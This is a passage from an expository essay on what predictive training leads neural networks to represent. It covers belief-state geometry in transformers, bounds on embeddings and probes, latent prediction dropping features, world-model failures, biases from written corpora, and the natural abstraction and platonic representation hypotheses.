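where the entry in row i and column j of T<sup>(x)</sup> is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues used a three-state process called Mess3, for which the belief states an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal. The test was demanding because a network would be unlikely to produce the same fractal by accident.

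They trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens without giving it the hidden states. They then ran every possible input sequence through the model and fitted a linear map from its final-layer state, a vector of 64 numbers, to the ideal observer's belief state. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone does not produce the fractal.

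In Mess3, however, differences between belief states appear directly in the next-token probabilities, so a model that tracked only those probabilities would pass too. Random–Random–XOR can separate the two possibilities because many of the 36 belief states an ideal observer can reach give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched those between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the transformer retained distinctions that made no difference to the next-token prediction.

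The researchers recovered these distinctions only by combining the states of all the layers. No single layer represented them well, including the final layer, which feeds the prediction head, so a probe on one layer could easily have missed them. The linear form was not inevitable, since someone had built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

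These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the belief representations would change the predictions. They also point out that a belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a model's internal state has. A language model would have to compress it, and their theory does not yet explain what information would be lost.

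Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models, the largest with nine billion weights. Without further training, they prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves, so the model had to infer each process from the sequence in its prompt. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Writing the appropriate belief state into the part of the representation that the probe had found left the model's predictions about as accurate as before, while writing in an unrelated belief state made them much worse.

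This is good evidence that real language models track hidden states, as toy networks do. But the team had chosen processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the results don't show how often this happens. On four representative processes, one of the larger models, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as well as an observer who uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. For most combinations of model and process, the internal states contained enough information for better predictions than the model made. In Chedid's terms, some of the excess loss came from how the models used their representations, not from missing information. It is also unclear whether the parts of a belief state that don't affect the next token influence the model's later predictions.

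The theorems describe predictors with the lowest possible loss, which trained models do not reach. The experiments test trained models, but only on processes whose hidden states a researcher can list. Nobody can write down the ideal belief state for a novel or a newspaper, so researchers cannot check a language model against it.

### People as hidden states

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." Shai and colleagues call this kind of intuition natural but not formal. The theory of belief states makes it more exact by saying that a hidden fact is worth tracking to the extent that it changes the probabilities of later text. When people write about people, many of the hidden facts that change those probabilities are about minds.

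Suppose a story's narrator tells the reader that the hospital sent Ana's brother home this morning, but nobody tells Ana. The next sentence is "Ana took a taxi to the hospital." A model that represents only where the brother is might give "hospital" a probability of 0.05. A model that also represents what Ana believes might give it 0.6, which would reduce the loss on that word from 3.00 nats to 0.51.

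What Ana wants also affects what is likely to come next. If the earlier chapters have shown that she is avoiding her brother, she may well take the taxi to her office. When her sister hears about it, she might say "coward" or "poor thing", depending on what she thinks people owe their brothers and what she thinks Ana knew. A model can predict such remarks better if it represents both the norm and the circumstances that excuse someone from it. Blame, praise, apology and advice are all common in writing, so representing these would often improve its predictions.

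Most texts have an author whom the model cannot observe. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate components of the process that generates the data, so that a model has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in. The same reasoning applies to moral views. If a Victorian preacher and a modern advice columnist would finish the same sentence about divorce differently, a model that merged their views into one averaged morality would predict both badly. Predictive training should therefore reward a model for representing many people's values separately, along with cues to whose values a text expresses. This gives no reason to expect the model to treat any one set of values as correct.

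*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental analogue. The researchers connected two simple automata so that each took the other's outputs as inputs, and trained a transformer to predict the joint sequence. The transformer came to represent each automaton's hidden state in a separate part of the transformer's internal state, and a linear probe recovered both hidden states with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the part representing one automaton with the corresponding part from a different sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that would be correct if only that automaton's state had changed.

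Representing the two separately also saves space. If the automata have R and S hidden states, and the second has X possible outputs, the number of dimensions needed is

$$R \times S \times X - 1 \;\text{ jointly, but only }\; R + S \times X - 2 \;\text{ separately}$$

With ten hidden states each and three outputs, the figures are 299 and 38. Keeping track of individuals can therefore help a predictor when capacity is limited, even though the loss has no term for them.

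This result is far from showing that a model represents what Ana believes or wants. An automaton's hidden state is not a belief or a want, and the transformer represented an observer's estimate of that state. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as two agents acting on each other, so a good description of that form doesn't show that there really were two agents. They also found that recording the behaviour more coarsely can destroy the separation, which could be a serious problem for text because it is a very coarse record of what people do. The intervention also failed for some of the processes they tried.

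As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and prediction requires only a distribution over future tokens. So even a perfect predictor can treat two accounts of Ana's motives as one if the difference would never affect what anyone writes. A real model may also rely on simpler cues. It might raise the probability of "hospital" just because the word appeared a few lines earlier, without representing what Ana believes. The argument gives a good reason to look for concepts of people in language models, but researchers still have to test whether the models have them.

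### What a later task can use

Information in a representation helps with a later task only if the method used for that task can extract it. This is easy for sentiment classification, because a developer can add "This film was" to the end of a review and compare the probabilities of "wonderful" and "dreadful". The model then classifies the review by predicting the next word. Wang credits the general version of this point to Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2021), who showed that next-word prediction can help with classification when the task can be recast as completing a sentence, and quantified the resulting error. Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) studied the transfer from pretraining to two-way classification under a particular model of how the probabilities arise.

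Wang's own theory starts with the words. A model that gives the probability of every token in every context also implies, by Bayes' rule, how likely each context is given the token. It therefore contains an estimate of where each word tends to occur, which nobody trained it to produce. Wang compares two tokens by the Hellinger distance H between their distributions of contexts:

$$H^2(v_1, v_2) = 1 - \sum_{c} \sqrt{p(c \mid v_1)\, p(c \mid v_2)}$$

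This is 0 if the two tokens occur in exactly the same contexts with the same frequencies, and 1 if they never share a context. Let d be the ordinary distance between the lists of numbers that the model stores for the two tokens, their embeddings. Wang's first theorem is that

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-b^2 d^2/8}} - \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p}} \;\le\; H(v_1, v_2) \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-B^2 d^2/8}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p}}$$

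where ε is the model's average excess loss over a perfect predictor, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and b and B are positive constants that depend on the model. If ε is zero, tokens with the same distribution of contexts must have the same embedding, and tokens with different distributions must have different ones. Similarity here means similarity of use, so "kind" and "cruel" may end up fairly close, because people often write them in the same places.

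The error term, √(ε/p), limits what the theorem can guarantee. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 0.03 for a token of frequency 10⁻³, which leaves an informative bound. For a token of frequency 10⁻⁶ it is 1, and since H can't exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing. An excess loss of 10⁻⁶ is also extremely low, since three merged pairs of contexts like the "pain" example, each accounting for one token in a million, would together exceed it.

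Wang tested the idea in a simulation with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms, where each token depended on the three before it. Wang trained a small transformer on 500,000 examples without giving it the groupings. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the two groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the dissimilarity of their contexts (1 would mean the two orderings were identical).

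The theorem does not explain this result. The lowest excess loss Wang reports for the simulation is 0.074, which gives an error term of about 1.9 for a token of average frequency (1 in 48). The bound is useless at that size, yet the embeddings recovered the structure well, which suggests that the bound is very conservative. But the simulation has none of the many rare tokens found in natural language, so it can't show whether the same would hold for them.

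A second theorem concerns linear probes on the representation of the context. The probe labels a position in a text using only the preceding words, for example by whether the word there names a harm to someone. Wang counts a word as favouring a label if the label is likely when that word occurs. "Pain", "grief" and "agony" would favour "harm". The evidence for a label in a given context is then roughly the total probability of the words that favour it, weighted by how strongly they favour it. If these words occur in similar contexts, their embeddings lie close together and a single direction in the representation can stand for all of them, so a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, can predict the label.

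With enough labelled examples, the probe's excess error rate, compared with the best possible classifier, is with high probability at most

$$C\left(\frac{c_1}{n} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho_0} + \frac{r^4 M^4}{16} + c_2\,\delta\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}$$

Here n is the number of labelled examples, ρ₀ is the least total evidence that any context provides, r is the spread of the embeddings of words that favour the same label, and M is the largest size a representation can have. C, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent depends on β, which is higher when fewer contexts are nearly tied between two labels. More labelled data shrinks the first term, and better prediction shrinks the second and helps limit the third.

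Better prediction does not reduce δ, the mismatch between the labels and the evidence from likely words. If the evidence favours "harm" over "no harm" by 0.9 to 0.1, but the true probabilities of the labels are 0.6 and 0.4, that context contributes a mismatch of one third. The theorem also assumes that the labelled texts have the same distribution of contexts as the pretraining text, so its guarantee does not cover new kinds of situation.

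The bound therefore supports a limited form of the coverage sense. A probe should do well when the words likely to appear at a position are good evidence for the label. The legal adviser needs to know whether a promise has been released, and the next word may seldom be evidence of that. In that case δ is large, and no improvement in next-token prediction will lower the bound. The probe may still succeed, since the bound is only an upper limit on the error. For instance, the model may represent the release because it will matter to the text many pages later.

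## What predictive training leaves out

One way to test the coverage sense is to train a model by prediction alone, choose a goal afterwards, and check whether the model kept the information needed for that goal. Pendharkar (June 2026) did this in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, using simple synthetic images. Each is a 12 × 12 greyscale picture of waves that move in a regular way, with a patch in one corner that shows a single bit.

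Pendharkar varied the bit's role. When the bit is relevant, the agent earns reward by choosing the action that matches it. A controllable bit changes with the agent's action, while an uncontrollable one behaves like a fair coin tossed at every step. The data for the results below came from agents that acted at random.

The experiment tested latent prediction, in which a network learns to predict its own internal state for the next picture instead of the picture itself. Some other networks learned to reconstruct pictures, and others combined latent prediction with reward labels. The experiment then tested whether linear probes could read the bit from each network's internal state. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

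| The bit | Reconstruction | Latent prediction | Latent prediction with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, relevant | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Controllable, irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Uncontrollable, irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Uncontrollable, relevant | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last row covers a case like a traffic light, which a driver can't control but has to see. In Pendharkar's separate comparison for this case, latent prediction had an accuracy of 0.51, and the internal state carried an estimated 0.00 nats of information about the bit, out of a possible 0.69. The network's states still varied in about 40 dimensions, so it had not failed altogether. Making the internal state 64 times larger raised the accuracy only to 0.56, whereas reward labels on 2% of the steps raised it to 0.77, and labels on 5% raised it to 1.00.

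Pendharkar calls the controllable, relevant bit a trivial case that every objective keeps, but in the full results plain latent prediction is at chance on that bit too. The method therefore lost this patch whatever its role, and only the reward indicated which bits were worth keeping. The study is also small, with three training runs per condition, and Pendharkar doesn't claim to know how often natural data contain such features.

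### Learned targets and fixed targets

In latent prediction, an encoder f turns each observation o into an internal state, and a predictor g tries to minimise

$$\left\| g(f(o_t)) - f(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

The encoder therefore produces both the evidence and the target. If it gave every picture the same state, the loss would be zero and the state would be useless. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes the usual safeguard in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target, and the loss can't adjust that copy directly. Pendharkar used this safeguard and added a penalty on states that vary too little.

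Such safeguards prevent total collapse, but the encoder can still drop a single feature. Suppose the state represents the bit as +s or −s, and the bit keeps its value from one step to the next with probability p. The best possible prediction has an average squared error of

$$4p(1-p)\,s^2$$

For a fair coin this error is s², and the encoder can reduce it to zero by shrinking s until it no longer represents the bit. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the waves supply enough variation to satisfy it. If p is 1, the error is zero whatever s is, so keeping or dropping the bit makes no difference to the prediction loss. This may be why a version that also received the agent's action did no better on the controllable bits, although the action made them predictable. In a second environment, latent prediction did keep a bit that never changed.

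Dropping unpredictable detail is often useful, but it is a problem when the detail is important. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that predicting representations works better than reconstructing the input when strong irrelevant noise hides the important features, and worse when the noise is weak.

Even then, latent prediction may keep the feature if other things depend on it. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light whose colour is hard to predict but helps predict whether traffic will stop. Levy's experiments show that unpredictable features can become better represented when they help predict others. Pendharkar's bit affected nothing else in the pictures, so it could not be kept for this reason.

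The target in next-token prediction is the word the author wrote, so it is fixed. Suppose a text says that the light turned red or green, with equal probability. The average loss on the colour is 0.693 nats, and no change to the model's internal states can remove it. Now suppose the next sentence reports whether a driver stopped, and drivers obey the light 95% of the time. The average loss on that report is 0.199 nats for a model that retains the colour and 0.693 nats for one that does not. The unavoidable loss on the colour does not affect this reduction in loss on the report.

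But if no later word depends on the colour, a language model can discard it without predicting any worse. Pendharkar's reconstruction network had to reproduce the patch itself, so its perfect score is weak evidence about next-token prediction. A network trained to predict the pixels of the next picture would be a closer comparison, and its training would not reward it for retaining the result of a coin toss. Value equivalence, by contrast, would require the agent to keep the bit but allow it to ignore the waves.

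### When the observations can't show what matters

StarWM, a system for learning to control simulated robots from video, shows the same problem in a more realistic setting. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would ignore distracting backgrounds. They built it on DreamerV3, which reconstructs every pixel, so most of its training signal comes from whatever fills most of the frame. StarWM uses an attention mechanism to select which parts of the picture go to the dynamics model. Two self-supervised tasks train the attention: working out the agent's action from consecutive frames, and telling consecutive frames apart from randomly chosen ones.

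These self-supervised tasks favour things that the agent moves, and things that stay the same within an episode but differ between episodes. The ball in Ball-in-cup fits neither description, because it moves only passively. The agent's average return was 98 with random images in the background and 114 with a continuous video. These returns rose to 303 and 304 when reward also trained the attention. In Reacher, the target stays still throughout an episode, and the self-supervised version scored 690 against random images. Its score fell to 391 against a continuous video, which was also consistent within each episode and drew the attention away from the target. Adding reward raised the score against the video to 789.

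Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues call this a limitation of self-supervision in general, since one can't tell from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task. That is right for any system that has to select what to represent. A model that reconstructs everything avoids the choice only if it has the capacity to represent everything. In one of their tests, DreamerV3 encoded an object's shape but lost it over 15 steps of imagined future, apparently because the moving background took up so much of its capacity.

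### What the next word leaves undetermined

Even when a language model predicts a word well, the loss may leave its internal state only loosely constrained. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, make this argument about the final state h, which affects the prediction only through its products with the stored vectors w<sub>j</sub> of the tokens. A standard calculation shows how loose the constraint is. If the prediction is already as good as possible, moving h a small distance ε in a direction u increases the loss by about

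$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_{j \sim p}(u \cdot w_j)$$

where p is the predicted distribution. Take two possible next words whose products with u differ by 1. If they are equally likely, the variance is 0.25, but if one has a probability of 0.99, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. So the more confident the prediction, the less the loss resists changes to the state. In ordinary training, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that final states came to point in increasingly similar directions and to use fewer dimensions.

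Their remedy adds a second task, predicting from the final state the state that the model's own early layers will compute for the next token, which carries more of that token's meaning in context. This is latent prediction with a learned target, but the model still trains on the token loss, so the early layers can't discard information needed to predict the next word. In a model with nine billion weights, the addition raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, from 15.29% to 21.00%, and the average over 13 benchmarks from 40.27 to 42.94. The score on one benchmark fell slightly.

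The added task made the model's frozen states better representations of sentences on 23 of 25 tasks, while its next-token loss on new text stayed about the same. So two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how useful their states are for later tasks. The narrowing of the states may not be the cause, though. When the researchers simply penalised states for being similar, the average score on five benchmarks did not improve (20.79, against 21.10 for ordinary training).

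In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a related addition, having the model predict its own next internal state given the next token. They argue that ordinary transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a state that changes by consistent rules. This agrees with the point that a transformer can look back at old tokens instead of carrying a summary forward.

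### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Kepler predicted a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, and Newton explained the orbit by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer makes the same step from prediction to explanation. They trained one on the planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further, on a small number of correct examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet.

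The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found a different formula each time, including one based on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Part of the gap may come from the data, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it does. This would be another case of a predictor failing to learn something that barely affects the sequence it predicts. This explanation is weaker for the poor results in our own solar system, where the planets' masses are fixed and the correct examples could reveal them.

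Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure with the board game Othello. Their models had learned to predict moves from records of games, and about 90% of the moves they ranked first were legal. When the researchers trained a model further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the right one. In another test, the researchers gave boards arbitrary labels and checked whether models that learned a few of these labels would treat different boards differently. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 out of a perfect 1, while one trained to predict moves scored only 0.62.

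This seems to conflict with the Random–Random–XOR experiment, where a transformer kept distinctions that did not affect the next token, but the two studies measured different things. Shai and colleagues looked for differences between internal states, while Vafa and colleagues tested which differences a model relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. A model could retain the whole board in its internal states and still generalise mostly according to which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues' test is more relevant to a developer who wants to add a goal with little data.

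Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the planetary failure came largely from how Vafa and colleagues set up the model. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens forced the model to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up.

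Whether the transformer learned a Newtonian representation still depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the ellipse). The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, which is among the inputs, so the information was always present. However, its form suited some later uses better than others. For example, predicting where a rocket would go after firing its engine would require the force.

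Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the underlying mechanism. Their experiment shows that the objective alone doesn't determine which model a network learns, because both of their transformers were trained to predict the next position.

A more general worry is that networks may organise what they know badly. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one regularity as several separate pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. A language model might, for instance, have one concept of promising for friends and another for contracts, and the second might be mixed up with formal language. Its answers could all be correct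 until someone tried to change one thing. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues that two representations can fit all the same observations but imply different results for an intervention.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that next-token training always produces disorder. It reports that when transformers were trained to predict the next token in sequences from processes made of several parts, they represented the parts separately. In one case, this needed only 10 dimensions, where a joint representation would have needed 242. But the researchers had built the processes from parts that separate cleanly, and it is less clear that promising, loyalty and fear of being found out do so in ordinary writing.

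### Errors that come from predicting text

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the right answer doesn't depend on whether the hidden message is a likely sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still decode likely sentences more accurately, because they expected training on next-word prediction of Internet text to leave models sensitive to the probability of their answers, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. Their experiments supported this for several models.

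The model may be weighing the letters against how common each word is. Suppose the letters, as far as the model can decode them, support an unusual word over a common one by 20 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. Combining the two favours the common word by 5 to 1. This is the wrong way to decode a cipher, though it would be right for reading a smudged letter.

McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reinforcement learning had trained to reason step by step. It did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Some effects appeared only in harder tasks. The model sorted ordinary word lists equally well in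 alphabetical and reverse order, but when every word began with "i", it did substantially worse at reverse order, the less common task.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a related pattern in GPT-4o. On shift ciphers, the model's accuracy usually declined from the first letter of an answer to the third, except for English words with a shift of three, where it may have memorised examples. These models are old now, and later training may have removed much of the effect. High scores on easy tasks would not show that it had, because o1-preview got those tasks right while still showing the effect.

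If the same pull affects judgements about people, a model would be least reliable about people with unusual wishes. Asked what Ana wants for her brother's funeral, it might lean towards what sisters usually want, even after reading a letter in which she asks for something different. The model could represent her wish correctly but still give it too little weight.

### The corpus as a filter

The omissions described so far come from what a model does with its data, but a corpus already leaves out most of what happens. Whether this matters depends on who left it out. One of Pendharkar's networks learned to work out an agent's action from two consecutive images. When the agents acted at random, the network did not keep the relevant but uncontrollable bit. When they usually chose the rewarded action, it kept the bit perfectly, because the bit now helped explain their actions. Pendharkar rightly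 says that the actions supplied the supervision, so unsupervised learning did not preserve the bit on its own.

People choose their words for reasons, and a model that predicts those words has to learn much of what the reasons depend on. This may be an important part of why language models learn so much about what people care about without being rewarded for it. Their representations are therefore independent of the developer's later goal, but not of goals altogether, because people's goals shaped what they wrote in the training data.

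Writers' goals also distort what text shows about the world. Suppose people keep 950 out of 1,000 promises, and writers mention one in a hundred kept promises and one in five broken ones. The corpus will then contain about 9.5 kept promises and 10 broken ones. A perfect predictor of this text would assign a probability of about 50% to a promise being broken, which is accurate for the text, although people break only 5% of their promises.

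The same corpus contains some evidence of how often people really break promises. Characters lend money, wait at stations and are shocked when nobody comes, which would make little sense if half of all promises were broken. A model could therefore represent both how often promises fail in life and how often they fail in stories. But the loss only rewards it for using each rate where that helps predict the text, and a developer who asks about promises may get the rate from stories.

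Other things go unwritten because everybody knows them, or because nobody can put them into words. A nurse may notice from the way an old man holds a cup that he is in pain. In her notes, she records only that she called the doctor at three o'clock and that the patient was comfortable by evening. A model trained on many such notes could learn that something worried her, and even predict what the doctor would find. It could not learn how she could tell, because the only trace of the cue in the text is her decision to call. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help. Recordings of the ward might, although a video model trained by latent prediction could still drop a slight hand movement.

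When people are rarely described, a model has little text about them to learn from, and guarantees such as Wang's become weak for rare words. Other people may also have written most of that text. A live-in domestic worker may appear in her employer's messages, in an agency's contract and perhaps in a court file. A model that predicts all three well will represent her punctuality, her fee and the charge against her. Suppose she believes that the family promised to pay for her daughter's schooling, but never says so because she is afraid of losing her job. Nothing in those documents depends on that belief, so predicting them doesn't require the model to distinguish her from a worker who was promised nothing.

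Collecting more text from the same employers and courts would give the model more information about them. If that text leaves out a woman's own account, somebody would have to ask her for it, and she would have to feel safe enough to answer.

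## Whether different training objectives lead to the same concepts

A network trained to predict text is penalised for different mistakes than one trained to earn a reward, but both have to deal with the same world. If there are only a few good ways to summarise that world, both networks may learn them. Their concepts would then be goal-independent in the convergence sense, and the developer's choice of objective would matter less.

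### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he splits it into three claims. The first is that many kinds of agent, if selected to do well in our world, will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that people mostly use these abstractions too. The third is that the abstractions consist mainly of information that stays relevant far from its source.

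Wentworth gives the example of a gear in a gearbox. Noise wipes out almost all information about the vibrations of the gear's atoms before that information can affect the rest of the machine. The gear's rotation speed does affect the rest of the machine, because it determines the speed of the next gear. Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this to any world where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that each step passes on almost perfectly.

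This is a strict standard. Suppose each step in a chain passes on a yes-or-no fact correctly 90% of the time. After n steps, the probability that the message is still right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.8^{\,n}\right)$$

which is 0.55 after ten steps and 0.506 after twenty, barely better than guessing. A fact that every step copies without error is still intact after a million.

A tree's height, position and species affect the birds that nest in it, the logger who fells it and an aerial photograph of it, but the arrangement of molecules in one of its leaves affects none of them. The hypothesis therefore predicts that very different observers will have something like the concept "tree", and that researchers should be able to find it inside a neural network. Wentworth thinks this would also explain how a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2<sup>2<sup>1,000,000</sup></sup>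 ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so the baby must already favour a tiny fraction of them.

The prediction about values is more modest. Wentworth points out that people care about trees and windows, not fluctuations in quantum fields, so anyone trying to learn human values could ignore nearly all the possible ways of ranking quantum fields. But knowing which concepts people use isn't enough to identify their values, since two observers can share the concept "tree" even if one wants timber and the other wants shade.

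Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that people sometimes change their minds about the right categories, as they did when they stopped calling whales fish. Wentworth replies that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a whale lies at the edge of two clusters. You learn more about its body shape by comparing it with fish, and more about its metabolism and genes by comparing it with mammals. This seems right about whales, but it also means that an observer's purpose determines which clusters are worth using, even if the clusters exist for anyone to find.

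The abstractions a system learns also depend on where it observes from. Filan imagines a house whose antennas broadcast *The Simpsons* in one direction and the occupants' heart rates in another, and Wentworth agrees that observers in the two directions would find different abstractions. He also says that his mathematics doesn't yet specify which agents will converge on the same abstractions. An agent could perform well without converging, for example by encrypting all its inputs, computing on what looks like noise and decrypting the result. He expects agents to favor natural abstractions because strategies based on them still work when the data change a little.

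### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that networks trained with different objectives, datasets and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers can test this claim on existing networks. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and text as the shadows.

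To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image i, they found the k = 10 other images with the closest internal states in the vision model, a set we can call S<sub>f</sub>(i). For its caption, they found the ten other captions closest in the language model, S<sub>g</sub>(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that match:

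$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_f(i) \cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that the two models always have the same neighbours, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and reported the highest.

Rotating a model's internal states doesn't change this score, but stretching them in one direction can. As Wang's formula showed, two models can make identical predictions while placing concepts at different distances from one another. A low score therefore shows that two models arrange information differently, but they may still hold the same information.

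Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that, on average, about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under some conditions, the best such learner gives two observations a and b a similarity of

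$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and c is a constant. Suppose dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as chance would suggest, both in photographs and in descriptions. A learner trained on either will then give them a similarity of ln 8, or 2.08, plus the constant.

The derivation assumes that every event has exactly one image and one description, and that no two events share either. It also gives both learners the same objective. It can therefore explain why different kinds of data might lead to the same representation, but not why different objectives would.

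Huh and colleagues use a different argument for training objectives, that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. This argument works only if the tasks are varied enough, as the delivery robot example showed. They accept that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts and never converge.

### Better controls and larger samples

Researchers disagree about how good this evidence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but doubts that the models and their capacity fully explain the convergence.

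*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger models can look more similar by accident. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the internal states, even when the states are unrelated. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so the best match among them is more likely to be high by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions among the images many times and recalculate the score each time, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

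$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 afterwards. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

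Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make, and these will usually be different items. The researchers therefore kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections.

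*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) returned to small samples but used cleaner captions and newer models, including language models specialised for comparing texts. The scores below all use ten neighbours.

| Comparison of image and text models | Pairs searched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, highest score | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Koepke and colleagues, small collection | 1,024 | 0.135 |
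| Koepke and colleagues, large collection | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Herbst and colleagues, clean captions | 1,024 | above 0.3 |

The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give, so the models share something. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so searching more items doesn't fully explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the agreement between image and text models held steady as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, which suggests that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is really about broad categories.

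Longer captions increased agreement between image and text models only up to about 100 to 250 words. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, image and text models given long captions agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other. On a stricter measure, which compares the ranking of all the distances between items, they agreed only 51–58% as much. Agreement wasn't limited to broad differences, though, since the figure on the stricter measure was 77–85% within single categories of image. Koepke and colleagues describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, von Uexküll's term, rather than one shared picture of reality.

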